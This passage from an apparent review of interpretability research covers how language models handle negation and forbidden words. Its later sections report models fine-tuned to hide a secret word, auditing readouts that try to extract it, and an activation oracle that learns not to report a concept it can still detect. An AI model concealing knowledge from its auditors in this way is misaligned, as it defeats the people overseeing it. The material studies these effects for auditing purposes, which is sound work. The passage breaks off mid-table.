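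Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with the larger sets of answers from their patching experiments, because a single pair like "dog" and "frog" might not represent the possible answers well. Negative accuracy rose by 4 to 8 points, to between 52.8% and 64.2%, and sensitivity was at least 97.1%, so the choice of words does not explain the gap between the two measures. Their comparison with arbitrary tokens showed that the sensitivity was not due to chance.

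Sensitivity is still an easy test to pass, since it counts a shift of 0.01 the same as a shift of 6. It also compares "not" with "indeed", and "indeed" may strengthen "frog". A third prompt with neither word would show how much of the shift comes from "not". Negative accuracy compares only the answers chosen for the test, so a model that prefers "dog" to "frog" could still complete the sentence with "toad".

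### How often models repeat the original answer

Yoon and colleagues looked at the answers that models write. Their benchmark has 105,048 pairs of plain and negated questions, and they kept about half for testing. They first checked whether a model answered the plain question correctly, then whether it gave the same answer to the negated one. If the answer changed, they checked whether it was still of the right kind, such as a city. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, made these judgements. When judging whether an answer was repeated, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 98% of the cases compared.

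| Model | Plain question correct | Original answer repeated | Changed answer of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B-IT | 32.6% | 60.9% | 94.3% |
| Gemma 3-12B-IT | 41.9% | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 3-27B-IT | 44.8% | 37.4% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.3% | 71.1% | 87.2% |
| OLMo 3-7B-Instruct | 32.4% | 54.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% | 95.5% |
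| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% | 95.3% |

When a question is negated, the models usually either change to a suitable answer or repeat the one they gave to the plain question. Larger Gemma models repeat less, but the two closed models do no better than Gemma 3-27B-IT. Llama and OLMo took only the four text benchmarks, while the others also answered questions about images, so their averages aren't strictly comparable. *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* (2025) calls the same failure "negation blindness", in which models can answer the plain question but miss the contradiction in the negated one.

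Some of the repetition may occur because the questions are unusual. People seldom ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a model could treat the "not" as a mistake and answer the question without it. Models also fail on the more natural prompts that Zhou and colleagues used, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Across the six open models, models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it, as measured by the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. This may seem surprising, since a model has to know that Madrid is the capital of Spain to exclude it. The strength and shape of the relationship vary between models.

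Models also repeated the original answer more often when it was the answer they gave most often to negated questions. This held in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, and it fits the account in the previous section, in which the model tends to answer "Paris" whichever capital the question excludes. But the researchers identified the most frequent answer to negated questions from the same test outputs. If their count included repeated answers, an answer that a model often repeats would be more likely to be counted as its most frequent, and part of the difference would come from the counting method.

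### Late attention that favours the excluded answer

Zhou and colleagues tested for a shortcut with the cumulative form of Attention Sinking, which restricts the last token's attention in every layer from a chosen one onward. If accuracy on negated prompts rises when attention in those layers can't bring in new information, then that attention was, on balance, supporting the wrong answer.

Accuracy rose in all six models. The table also gives the result for the logit lens, which skips the later MLP layers as well.

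| Model | Unchanged | Late attention sunk | Logit lens | Best layer to start sinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% | 53.6% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 59.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% | 59.6% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 66.1% | 59.7% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2% | 65.9% | 61.6% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 68.7% | 61.6% | 21 of 32 |

Sinking helped more than the logit lens in every model, and in Llama the lens barely helped. This suggests that the later MLP layers contribute to correct answers on negated prompts, which agrees with the finding that some of these layers promote words such as "silver" for "not a gas".

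Zhou and colleagues chose the starting layer that gave the highest accuracy after sinking, using the same prompts on which they report accuracy. This inflates the results somewhat. If the four phrasings of each question count as one observation, an accuracy near 50% on 162 questions has a standard error of about 4 points, and the highest of about 30 such measurements will tend to lie above its true value. The gains of 17 points in Llama and 21 in Mistral are too large for this to explain, but the gains of about 8 points in the two Qwen models are less certain. Choosing the layer on half of the questions and measuring accuracy on the other half would remove the problem.

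Sinking could simply push the model away from "frog" on every prompt. Positive accuracy was close to its normal value at the best layer, but that doesn't rule this out. Suppose late attention always adds 3 to "frog" relative to "dog", so that removing it raises every difference by 3. A pair with differences of −5 on the "indeed" prompt and −2 on the "not" prompt would then have −2 and +1. The model would still answer "frog" to the "indeed" prompt but would now answer "dog" to the "not" prompt. A shortcut of this kind favors "frog" whether or not the prompt is negated, so it only does harm on the negated one.

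Zhou and colleagues suspect that the heads responsible rely on co-occurrence, promoting "frog" because it often appears near "amphibian". The experiment doesn't test this. It blocks attention throughout whole layers, so it doesn't identify individual heads, and it blocks attention to every earlier word except the first, so it doesn't show that the harmful information comes from "amphibian". Blocking attention to that word alone, one head at a time, would test the idea more directly.

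Late attention also doesn't explain most of the errors. In Llama, sinking it removed a net 17.3 of the 49.5 points of error, or about 35%. A more selective intervention might remove more, because the cumulative version blocks helpful heads along with harmful ones. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that sinking a small window of layers could give better results. They chose the cumulative version because it parallels the logit lens and because they aimed to show that a shortcut exists.

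### When the bias appears in training

Accuracy near 50% on negated prompts could also mean that a model is guessing. To test this, Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy at successive training checkpoints of OLMo-2. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training, then rose and levelled off. If the model had been guessing, accuracy would have stayed near 50%, so the early fall suggests a systematic bias toward the positive answer. The model was sensitive to "not" from an early stage, which suggests it was already reacting to the word while still getting many negated prompts wrong.

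Zhou and colleagues infer that the shortcut heads may have formed early. But their checkpoint results cover only the model's preferences, and they don't report sinking attention in the early checkpoints, so MLP layers could have produced the same bias. Dahiya and Blondin found a similar sequence in the Pythia models, where heads that copy a repeated name develop before the head that suppresses it. In both cases the model learns a simple association first and only later learns to override it, although nobody has identified the components involved in OLMo-2.

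### A correction that falls short

Yoon and colleagues asked whether the changes that "not" causes in successful cases are missing from the failures. They compared 1,272 negated factual questions that Gemma 3-12B-IT had either answered suitably or answered by repeating itself. Head L31H13, their main example of weaker retrieval, reduced its attention to words such as "Spain" in both groups:

| Outcome on the negated question | Attention without negation | Attention with negation |
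|---|---|---|
| suitable alternative | 36.3% | 8.6% |
| original answer repeated | 38.1% | 17.2% |

Without negation, the head's attention was nearly the same in the successes and the failures, and the small difference could be chance. Negation reduced that attention by about three quarters in the successes and by a little over half in the failures.

Questions the model gets wrong may differ from those it gets right in many other ways, such as how familiar the subject is. Each question came in up to four forms of negation, so the researchers could control for much of this. For 150 questions, the model succeeded with some forms and failed with others. Attention to the answer-bearing words was again higher in the failing forms, at 16.2% compared with 8.5%. This is the best evidence for a weak correction, since the underlying fact is the same in both cases. But it doesn't show that L31H13 causes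 the failures. Intervening on this head alone had only a tiny effect in successful cases, so its attention is better seen as an indicator of what the model is doing.

To test for a cause, the researchers took factual questions on which a model reliably repeated its answer and exaggerated the changes that negation had already made. They removed everything that five retrieval heads brought from the answer-bearing words, and they doubled the change in 256 selected neurons:

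new activation = negated activation + (negated activation − plain activation)

For example, a neuron that had fallen from 5 to 3 would fall to 1. The table shows how often each model still gave its original answer after the intervention, compared with 100% before it. The last column shows the results of applying the combined intervention to random heads and neurons in the same layers.

| Model | Heads | Neurons | Both | Random components |
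|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B-IT | 84.2% | 75.8% | 66.7% | 96.9% |
| Gemma 3-12B-IT | 94.9% | 58.6% | 57.6% | 98.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 97.2% | 63.7% | 64.0% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.7% | 60.0% | 54.3% | 98.0% |

Amplifying the changes overturned between a third and nearly half of the repeated answers. Most of this effect came from the neurons. Adding the heads overturned only one more case in a hundred in Gemma 3-12B-IT and none in Llama. This counts somewhat against weak retrieval as the main explanation, although five heads may be too few to block all retrieval of the original answer.

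The measure also does not show whether the new answer was suitable. In successful cases, doubling the neurons' changes had also made the alternative less likely, so some of the failed cases that no longer produced "Madrid" may have produced an unsuitable answer instead.

Yoon and colleagues found no evidence that models repeat a confident answer when the question is negated because certain heads retrieve that answer more strongly. If that were the cause, those heads should support the original answer more in cases where the model fails on the negated question than in cases where it succeeds. They tested this by removing the heads' contributions from the plain questions. In Gemma 3-12B-IT, the removal lowered the original answer's log-probability by 0.084 nats in cases that later succeeded and by 0.047 in cases that later failed, a difference that could be chance. No model showed stronger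 support in the failures, and in Gemma 3-4B-IT the support was clearly weaker. The link between confidence and repetition therefore has no established cause. The extra support might come from other heads or from MLP layers.

### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It starts from the change that "not" already makes to the model's logits and extends it:

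target logits = plain logits + β · (negated logits − plain logits)

With β = 1, the target is what the model already does. The method chooses the smallest β for which some other answer beats the original one by as much as the original led its closest rival on the plain question. Suppose that "Madrid" has a logit of 10 and "Paris" has 6 on the plain question, and that "not" changes these to 8 and 7. "Madrid" led by 4, so "Paris" must now lead by 4:

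(6 + β) − (10 − 2β) = 4, which gives β ≈ 2.67.

If "Madrid" had started at 13 and "not" had made the same changes, β would have to be 4.67, so more confident answers require a stronger correction. The researchers capped β at 20 and added a penalty for changing the model's predictions on plain questions.

They trained Gemma 3-12B-IT on negated questions from PopQA, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested it on held-out PopQA questions and the other five benchmarks. They compared ALiT with three standard methods: fine-tuning on a specified alternative, unlikelihood training, which penalises the original answer, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches the model to prefer an alternative to the original. They measured diversity as one minus the share of the most frequent answer within a category.

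| Training | Answer changed, PopQA | Answer changed, other benchmarks | Right kind of answer, other benchmarks | Diversity, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 58.1% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| fine-tuning | 96.8% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| unlikelihood | 99.95% | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| DPO | 100% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

All four methods nearly eliminated repetition on PopQA, but three of them had serious side effects. After unlikelihood training or DPO, only slightly more than half of the changed answers on the other benchmarks were of the right kind. Fine-tuning taught the model to rely on a few stock answers, which reduced its diversity on PopQA from 90.9% to 8.0%. ALiT avoided both problems, and the model's average score on four tests of general ability fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%.

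A model's stock answer to negated questions is wrong when the question excludes that answer. On questions whose original answer was also the stock answer, fine-tuning lowered the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%, while ALiT raised it to 40.2%. On the remaining questions, ALiT's rate was 67.1%. Both ALiT figures are well below its overall rates in the table, and Yoon and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, so the size of the improvement on stock-answer questions is uncertain.

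ALiT's success is useful but provides little evidence about why models fail, because methods not based on the diagnosis reduced repetition just as much. The researchers also don't report examining the trained model's internals, so ALiT could have strengthened the correction, weakened a shortcut, or done both.

### Do the explanations exclude each other?

Yoon and colleagues contrast their account with that of Zhou and colleagues, arguing that negation can fail because the correction itself is limited and not only because a separate mechanism competes with it. But a model with a logit difference of −5 on the plain prompt and −2 on the negated one would answer the negated prompt correctly if either late attention added 3 less to the wrong answer's logit or "not" raised the difference by 6 instead of 3. The success of either repair therefore doesn't show which part was at fault.

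The two groups may have described the same heads. In Gemma's failures, L31H13 still gives 17.2% of its attention to words such as "Spain", through which it retrieves "Madrid". This can be described as a correction that reduces retrieval incompletely, or as a shortcut in which late attention still promotes the excluded answer. But these heads also retrieve the right answer when the question isn't negated, so on questions like these, sinking late attention should reduce positive accuracy much more than it did on the prompts about amphibians. If it did, "shortcut" would be a misleading name for these heads.

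Gemma answered 150 questions correctly with one form of negation and incorrectly with another. A shortcut of fixed strength can't by itself explain this, so something about the model's response to the negation must have differed. But sinking late attention improved Llama's accuracy by 17 points, which suggests that late attention supported some of the wrong answers. Both explanations are therefore probably right about some failures, but no one has measured how many failures each one explains on the same prompts. Using the same prompts matters because a component's effect can depend on them. Al Mofael and colleagues found that ablating the same heads in GPT-2 Small weakened sensitivity to negation on their own sentences but slightly strengthened it on an outside dataset.

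Llama-3.1-8B would suit a joint experiment, since each group has studied a version of it. Researchers could give one version both kinds of prompt and match each failure with a success that had the same logit difference on the plain prompt. The total effect of "not" must then be smaller in the failure. To find where in the model the shortfall begins, they could measure the strength of the negation signal at the last token just before the late attention layers. If the signal is already weaker in the failures, the correction is weak from the start, and adding the missing amount should restore the right answer even with late attention intact. If the signal is equally strong in failures and successes but late heads still support "frog" or "Madrid" in the failures, only blocking those heads should help.

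## Does a concept disappear inside a model that is told not to mention it?

In psychology, the white-bear effect is the finding that telling people not to think of a white bear can make the thought come to mind more easily. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) cites the explanation that people must keep the thought in mind to check that they are avoiding it.

The comparison with language models suggests two separate claims. The first is that a forbidden concept can still be decoded from the activations while the model avoids the word. The evidence for this is good, but the result is less surprising than it sounds because the prompt usually contains the forbidden word. The second is that the prohibition makes the concept stronger than it would otherwise have been. This has little support as a general rule, although a prohibition does backfire on some prompts.

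### Five versions of the same request

Ramnauth and Scassellati tested both claims, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote 136 requests covering 17 concepts, such as "Describe an arctic environment" for the concept of a white bear, and ran each request in five versions:

| Condition | What follows the request |
|---|---|
| absent | nothing |
| mentioned | "Include white bear in the description." |
| suppressed | "Do not mention white bear." |
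| indirectly suppressed | "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions." |
| unrelated | "Do not mention flowers." |

For each concept and layer, they trained a linear probe to distinguish sentences about the concept from similar sentences without it. They then applied the probes to the model's activations in the five conditions, leaving out suppressed runs in which the model named the concept anyway. A score near 1 means that the probe detects the concept. At the positions of the words for the concept, the average scores were:

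| Layer | Absent | Suppressed | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.219 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.873 |
| 12 | 0.140 | 0.830 | 0.903 |
| 32 | 0.258 | 0.846 | 0.870 |

Scores for the concept were usually highest in the mentioned condition, lower in the suppressed condition, and far lower still in the absent condition. A strong white-bear effect would put the suppressed condition above the mentioned one, but Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that their experiments did not consistently show this.

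Layer 0 appears to be the embedding, since the paper lists 33 layers for a model that has 32. No attention or MLP layer has acted yet, but the gap between suppressed and absent is already 0.583, almost the same as the 0.588 at layer 32. Much of what the probe detects could therefore be the concept's name in the prompt. Comparing suppressed with mentioned is more informative, because both prompts name the concept. From layer 8 onwards, the prohibition lowers the probe's score by only 0.02 to 0.07.

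At a few early layers, scores were higher for suppressed prompts than for mentioned ones. The difference was clearest with probes that read only the last token, which at layer 3 scored 0.667 for suppressed prompts, 0.366 for mentioned ones and 0.389 for absent ones. The wording may explain this, since the suppressed prompt ends with the concept's name and the mentioned prompt ends with "in the description".

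### Does an indirect description remove the confound?

The indirect condition addresses the objection that the probe merely finds the forbidden name in the prompt. Ramnauth and Scassellati ran it in three models and averaged the scores over all layers:

| Model | Absent | Indirectly suppressed | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.138 | 0.553 | 0.772 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.088 | 0.459 | 0.550 |
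| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.131 | 0.537 | 0.708 |

The probes detect the concept even when the prompt does not name it, so they are not just responding to the name. But the prompt still describes the concept, calling a white bear "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". Models can work out an unnamed entity from a description, as they do in two-step questions, and would presumably do so here if the prompt asked them to include the animal.

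The experiment has no prompt that asks the model to include a concept by describing it, such as "Include a large white mammal living in arctic regions". Such a prompt would show whether the prohibition raises or lowers the score of a described concept. The existing comparison with "Include white bear" can't show this because it changes both the naming and the prohibition.

### Attention to the forbidden words

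If the model had to monitor a forbidden concept, it might attend to the words for it more. On average, it attended to them slightly less. These words received 1.19% of the attention when the prompt asked for the concept and about 1.00% when the prompt forbade it. (The paper's running text gives 0.1% for the second figure, but the difference in its table implies 1.00%.)

Forbidding the concept did not reliably raise attention to its words compared with forbidding an unrelated concept (an average of 1.04% versus 0.95%, p = .55). The comparison used only seven pairs, and its 95% interval runs from a 17% decrease to a 38% increase, so a moderate effect is still possible.

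A few heads behaved differently from the average. Head 4 in layer 14 put 6.8 percentage points more attention on the concept's words when the prompt forbade the concept than when it asked for it. The same head also showed the largest difference between prompts that forbade the concept and prompts that forbade something unrelated, at 5.3 points. The first comparison used 129 pairs and is fairly precise. But Ramnauth and Scassellati did not disable the head, so it is unclear whether the head makes the forbidden word less likely, as the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 Small does, or more likely.

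### Does the concept leak into the text?

Ramnauth and Scassellati also measured how similar the model's outputs were in meaning to the forbidden concept.

| Condition | Mean similarity | Outputs that name the concept |
|---|---|---|
| absent | 0.275 | 10.0% |
| mentioned | 0.395 | 48.3% |
| suppressed | 0.284 | 0% |
| indirectly suppressed | 0.282 | 0% |
| unrelated | 0.299 | 12.3% |

In matched pairs, outputs were 0.012 closer to the concept when the prompt told the model not to mention it than when the prompt left it out. This difference is a tenth of the effect of asking for the concept. The researchers interpret it as leakage. For example, when they told the model not to mention self-harm, it often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

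However, control outputs, produced when the model was forbidden to mention something unrelated, were 0.0115 more similar to the concept than the suppressed outputs were. The small rise over the absent condition may therefore come from adding any prohibition. If so, naming the concept in the prohibition moved the text away from the concept.

The researchers' selection of outputs complicates both comparisons. They left out suppressed outputs that named the concept, so the 0% in the table follows from the selection. The suppressed condition has 375 outputs and the absent condition has 408. If all 33 missing outputs named the concept, the instruction failed 8.1% of the time, which is hardly better than the 10.0% without an instruction. The selection also lowers the average similarity in the suppressed conditions only. Leaving out outputs that name the concept in every condition would give a fairer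 test.

### Rebound after "do not mention"

Mann and colleagues measured the probability of the forbidden word in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. Their dataset, ReboundBench, has about 5,000 prompts built from templates. Each prompt contains a topic, an instruction not to mention a certain word, and up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. If the forbidden word is "sheep", a semantic distractor might be a sentence about cows and pigs. Syntactic distractors are grammatical filler with little content, and repetition distractors restate the surrounding text without the forbidden word.

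The researchers define rebound as

rebound = log₂ p(word after this distractor) − average log₂ p(word after the longest distractors)

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rebound with semantic distractors peaked at about 13 bits, meaning the word was more than 8,000 times as probable at its peak as after the longest distractors. Across models, semantic distractors generally produced the strongest rebound and repetition the weakest. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

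This is weak evidence that the prohibition backfires. A word that has just appeared is often more probable than one that appeared a thousand tokens ago, so "Do mention sheep" might produce the same curve. Rebound must also approach zero at the longest distractors, because it is measured against them. Mann and colleagues also describe a neutral prompt without the instruction, but that prompt leaves out the forbidden word too. Neither comparison separates the effect of "do not" from the effect of naming the word.

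In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and distractor type, rebound had fallen to half its peak within the shortest quarter of distractors, although according to the paper's abstract, longer distractors intensify rebound.

### How causal is the circuit tracing?

Mann and colleagues disabled the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time and measured how the forbidden word's score changed. Heads in layers 0 to 7 tended to suppress the word. Layers 8 to 16 contained both suppressing and amplifying heads, and the strongest amplifiers were in layers 12 to 17. Typically, 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The researchers describe this as early suppression that the middle layers partly reverse.

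Disabling a head changed the output by up to 4 logits, which is causal evidence that these heads affect the forbidden word on these prompts, but not that they respond to the prohibition. Mann and colleagues don't report disabling the same heads on prompts that name the word without forbidding it, so an amplifying head could be an ordinary copying head.

They also don't specify whether they replaced each head's output with zeros or with an average. Disabling one head at a time can miss a head's effect if other heads compensate for its loss. Early suppression followed by amplification is therefore a plausible description of the results, but it isn't established.

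### How often does a prohibition backfire?

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions, each with one expected one-word answer, both with and without an instruction not to use that word. For example, the model might have to name the capital of France without using the word "Paris". The instruction raised the probability of the forbidden word on about 16% of the questions, so it seldom backfired. The share was 27.2% among the 624 questions where the model's most likely answer under the instruction contained the word, and 12.8% among the other 1,876. Even these increases may occur because the instruction names the word, while the question alone doesn't.

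Most failures had a different cause. The model broke the rule in 5% of samples when the forbidden word's probability before the instruction was below 20%, and in 44% when it was 80% or more. In the second group, the instruction lowered the word's probability by an average of 90 percentage points in successes but only 19 in failures. Part of that gap follows from the definition of a failure, which requires the word to remain probable.

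Attention did not explain the difference between failures and successes. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes. The first version of Rana's paper lacked this comparison.

The logit lens showed that successes and failures diverged only in layers 22 to 27, the last six. For words that started at 80% or more, the last layer made these direct contributions to the forbidden word's logit:

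| Outcome | MLP | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| success | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| failure | +12.4 | −0.8 |

The model's last MLP layer promotes the forbidden word even when the model does not output it. This resembles the earlier results on lists and forbidden facts, where models recall an answer and then suppress it.

Rana also patched in the state at the answer position from the run without the prohibition. In successful cases, patching after the last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38, but this simply restores the output of the run without the prohibition. Patching after layer 24 or 25 raised the probability by at most 0.07, so the last two layers could still apply most of the suppression, presumably by reading the instruction from earlier positions.

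### Models trained to keep a word secret

In all these experiments, the prompt names or describes the forbidden concept. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, avoided this by training the secret into the model. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a version of the game Taboo, in which each copy gives hints about one secret word without saying it. The word appears in neither the prompts nor the training data, so a readout that finds the word can't have taken it from the text. The researchers know the word, so they can score the readout.

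The researchers read the activations at layer 32 while the models gave hints, and excluded words the models had written. The table also shows how well another model could guess the word from the hints alone.

| Method | Correct per response | Correct at least once in ten responses |
|---|---|---|
| logit lens, top token | 16.5% | 35% |
| logit lens, top five tokens | 35.0% | 75% |
| SAE, top latent | 12.0% | 35% |
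| SAE, top five latents | 35.0% | 55% |
| another model's guess | 54.5% | 95% |

The secret word was often readable, but the hints revealed more than the readouts did. A model also has to use the word to give a good hint, so these results don't show whether the word is active when the model simply refuses to say it.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested the Taboo models both when they gave hints about their secret word and when users demanded it outright. A small auditor model guessed the word from a transcript, with or without help from a readout. When the Taboo models gave hints, logit lens and SAE readouts improved the guesses. The same readouts from the original Gemma did not, so the useful information came from the fine-tuning. When users demanded the word, all the methods largely failed. The researchers explain that a model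 can refuse without retrieving the word, which is represented in only a fraction of these runs. In the others, the concept may be absent.

The readouts looked much better in the researchers' earlier draft. They had not mixed unrelated conversations into the Taboo training, which biased the activations towards the secret word. They corrected this by adding ten times as many unrelated conversations as Taboo ones.

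The fine-tuning seems to suppress a particular English word more than its meaning. Cywiński and colleagues were far more successful when they asked for the word in another language and wrote the start of the model's reply. *Diff Mining* (2026) compared a fine-tuned model's logits with the original's and recovered "selfies" and "photographs" for a model whose secret word was "smile".

### When the readout is wrong

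Newer readouts recover the secret word more often. The method in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) ranked the word among its top four tokens for 17 of 21 Taboo models, and first for 12. It used only two formatting tokens at the start of each reply, so the hints could not supply the word.

A readout could also score well by naming common Taboo words regardless of which word the model was hiding. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checks for this with a method that describes activations in words. The descriptions named another model's secret word at most 1.9% of the time. In one model, they named the right word at 21% of positions in the user's message and 15% in the reply, so the word was already active before the model began its hint.

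In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) give examples of how a test can wrongly suggest that a concept is present or absent. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words. Probes identified the hidden word almost perfectly, even in unrelated conversations. But the training and test data came from the same fine-tuned copies, so a probe could succeed by recognising the copy. A logit-lens reading of the change caused by fine-tuning found the word easily during hints, but did little better than a shuffled-label baseline during some refusals and unrelated conversations.

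They also tested Activation Oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025). An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word in 94% of tests on models trained only to give hints. The rate fell to 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret, and to 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. Probes could still detect the word inside the failing oracles. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from its middle layers, especially layers 18 to 23, made the word more probable again. In these cases, the concept was still in the model under study, but the oracle had learned not to report it.

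## When does the evidence settle which of two mechanisms is at work?

Ablating a component, or patching it from another run, usually changes everything the component writes at once. For example, one attention output in Llama-3.1-8B might both promote "solid" and demote "gas" on a prompt about things that are not gases. Zhou and colleagues found both promoted and demoted words near layer 14. Ablating such an output would remove both effects, so the model would fail no matter which one had been producing the right answer.

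### What each kind of evidence can rule out

| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| logit lens on one component | a direct effect on "gas", if its score stays level with unrelated words | whether the output matters, and what it does through later layers |
| probe for "not" | a linear encoding of "not" at that position, if a well-trained probe fails | whether later layers use what a successful probe detects |
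| ablating or patching a whole component | a need for that component, if nothing changes and no other component compensates | which part of its output does the work |

A readout and an ablation can together settle the question when a component only suppresses or only constructs a concept. If a late head lowers the model's score for "gas" and raises nothing relevant, and the model fails when the head is ablated, researchers can reasonably conclude that the head works by suppression. When a component both suppresses and constructs, they need an intervention that separates the two effects.

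### Removing one part at a time

The test below is a proposal, and its numbers are invented. In a partial precedent, McDougall and colleagues studied copy suppression by keeping only the part of an attention head's output that lowers the logit of the word the head attends to.

Let c be the change that "not" makes to the attention output at the last position:

c = output on the "not a gas" prompt − output on the "indeed a gas" prompt

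Using the change, and not the output itself, means that weaker retrieval of "gas" counts as suppression too. Suppose that, compared with unrelated words, c raises "solid" by 3 and lowers "gas" by 2. The researcher splits it into three vectors:

c = solid part + gas part + remainder

The solid part changes only the score of "solid", the gas part changes only the score of "gas", and the remainder changes neither. Subtracting a multiple of the vector for "solid" would also change the score of "gas", because the vectors of related words overlap. In a toy model with two dimensions, let u(solid) = (1, 0), u(gas) = (0.6, 0.8) and c = (3, −4.75). The scores are then 3 for "solid" and 0.6 · 3 − 0.8 · 4.75 = −2 for "gas". Subtracting 3 · u(solid) leaves (0, −4.75), which scores 0 for "solid" but −3.8 for "gas", so it removes the construction but nearly doubles the suppression. The correct solid part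 is (3, −2.25), which scores 3 for "solid" and 0 for "gas", and the correct gas part is (0, −2.5). The two add up to c, so there is no remainder in this example.

The researcher then runs the "not" prompt several times, each time subtracting a different part of c from the attention output and recomputing all later layers. The table shows the logit difference between a right answer, "silver", and a wrong one, "helium", under five possible explanations.

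| Subtracted from the output | Solid part does the work | Gas part does the work | Each adds half | Either is enough | Remainder does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| solid part | −5 | +1 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| gas part | +1 | −5 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| both parts | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | +1 |
| all of c | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The bottom row is an ordinary patch from the "indeed" prompt, which gives the same result under every explanation. Subtracting each part separately distinguishes the first three explanations, but researchers also have to subtract both together to recognise a model for which either part is enough. The explanation in the last column is a real possibility, because two directions cover very little of a space with thousands of dimensions. If the model still answers "silver" after both parts are subtracted, the words at the top and bottom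 of the lens reading had little to do with its success.

A large effect in this test would be more informative than a null result, because later layers may read the concept along a different direction from the one the unembedding matrix uses for "solid". In that case, the concept would still be readable after the subtraction. Including several words on each side, such as "solid", "liquid" and "metal" against "gas" and "gaseous", reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

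A large effect also needs checking. The vectors for "solid" and "silver" may overlap, so subtracting the solid part could lower "silver" directly, even if no later layer uses "solid". Researchers could hold the later MLP outputs fixed to measure how much of the effect passes through them. They could also add the solid part alone to the "indeed" run. If this changes the answer from "helium" to "silver", the solid part is sufficient as well as necessary.

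### A recalled fact against a statement in the prompt

An older case shows how much readouts and interventions can establish without such a split. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google" from the prompt. On 10,000 such prompts, GPT-2 Small gave the copied word a higher probability than the recalled one 96% of the time.

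When the fact wins, the model may have either recalled "Apple" strongly or suppressed "Google". The logit lens results favoured suppression. Two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, supplied almost 70% of the head contributions that favoured "Apple" over "Google". McDougall and colleagues had already described both as copy-suppressing heads. Both attend mainly to "Google", and they lowered its logit by an average of 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other heads in the model. Neither supported "Apple" more than the average for its layer.

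Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the attention weight from the last position to "Google" by five in these two heads. In a separate experiment, they ablated the heads.

| Intervention in GPT-2 Small | Prompts on which the fact wins |
|---|---|
| none | 4% |
| attention to "Google" multiplied by 5 | 50% |
| both heads ablated | 0.65% |

In Pythia-6.9B, strengthening three attention weights raised the share from 30% to 50%.

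The evidence is consistent with suppression. Multiplying one attention weight strengthens only what the head brings from that word, and according to the lens, this contribution lowers "Google" without promoting "Apple". The two interventions also move the result in opposite directions, as expected if the heads suppress "Google". Since the heads are in the last two layers, few later components can change their effect.

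The 50% measures what the heads can do rather than their normal role. Ortu and colleagues changed the attention weights after the softmax, so a head's weights no longer added up to 1, and they chose the factor of five because it worked best of the four they tried. The ablation is better evidence of the heads' normal role, but it could show only a small effect because the fact won on only 4.13% of prompts to begin with.

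### What held in the replication

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the work and extended it to new prompts and to Llama-3.1-8B. They first found a fault in the data. The original study had meant to include only facts that the model completes correctly without the false statement, but GPT-2 Small gave the right word as its top prediction for just 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. After filtering the data again, they confirmed that attention contributes more than the MLP layers to the competition and that a few heads dominate it in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B. Strengthening the two heads in GPT-2 Small still raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%. (They call this intervention "ablation", although it makes the heads' effect stronger.)

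Their most useful result for separating the mechanisms comes from a change of wording. They replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", and counted the answers of GPT-2 Small:

| Answer to the question prompts | Heads unchanged | Attention multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|
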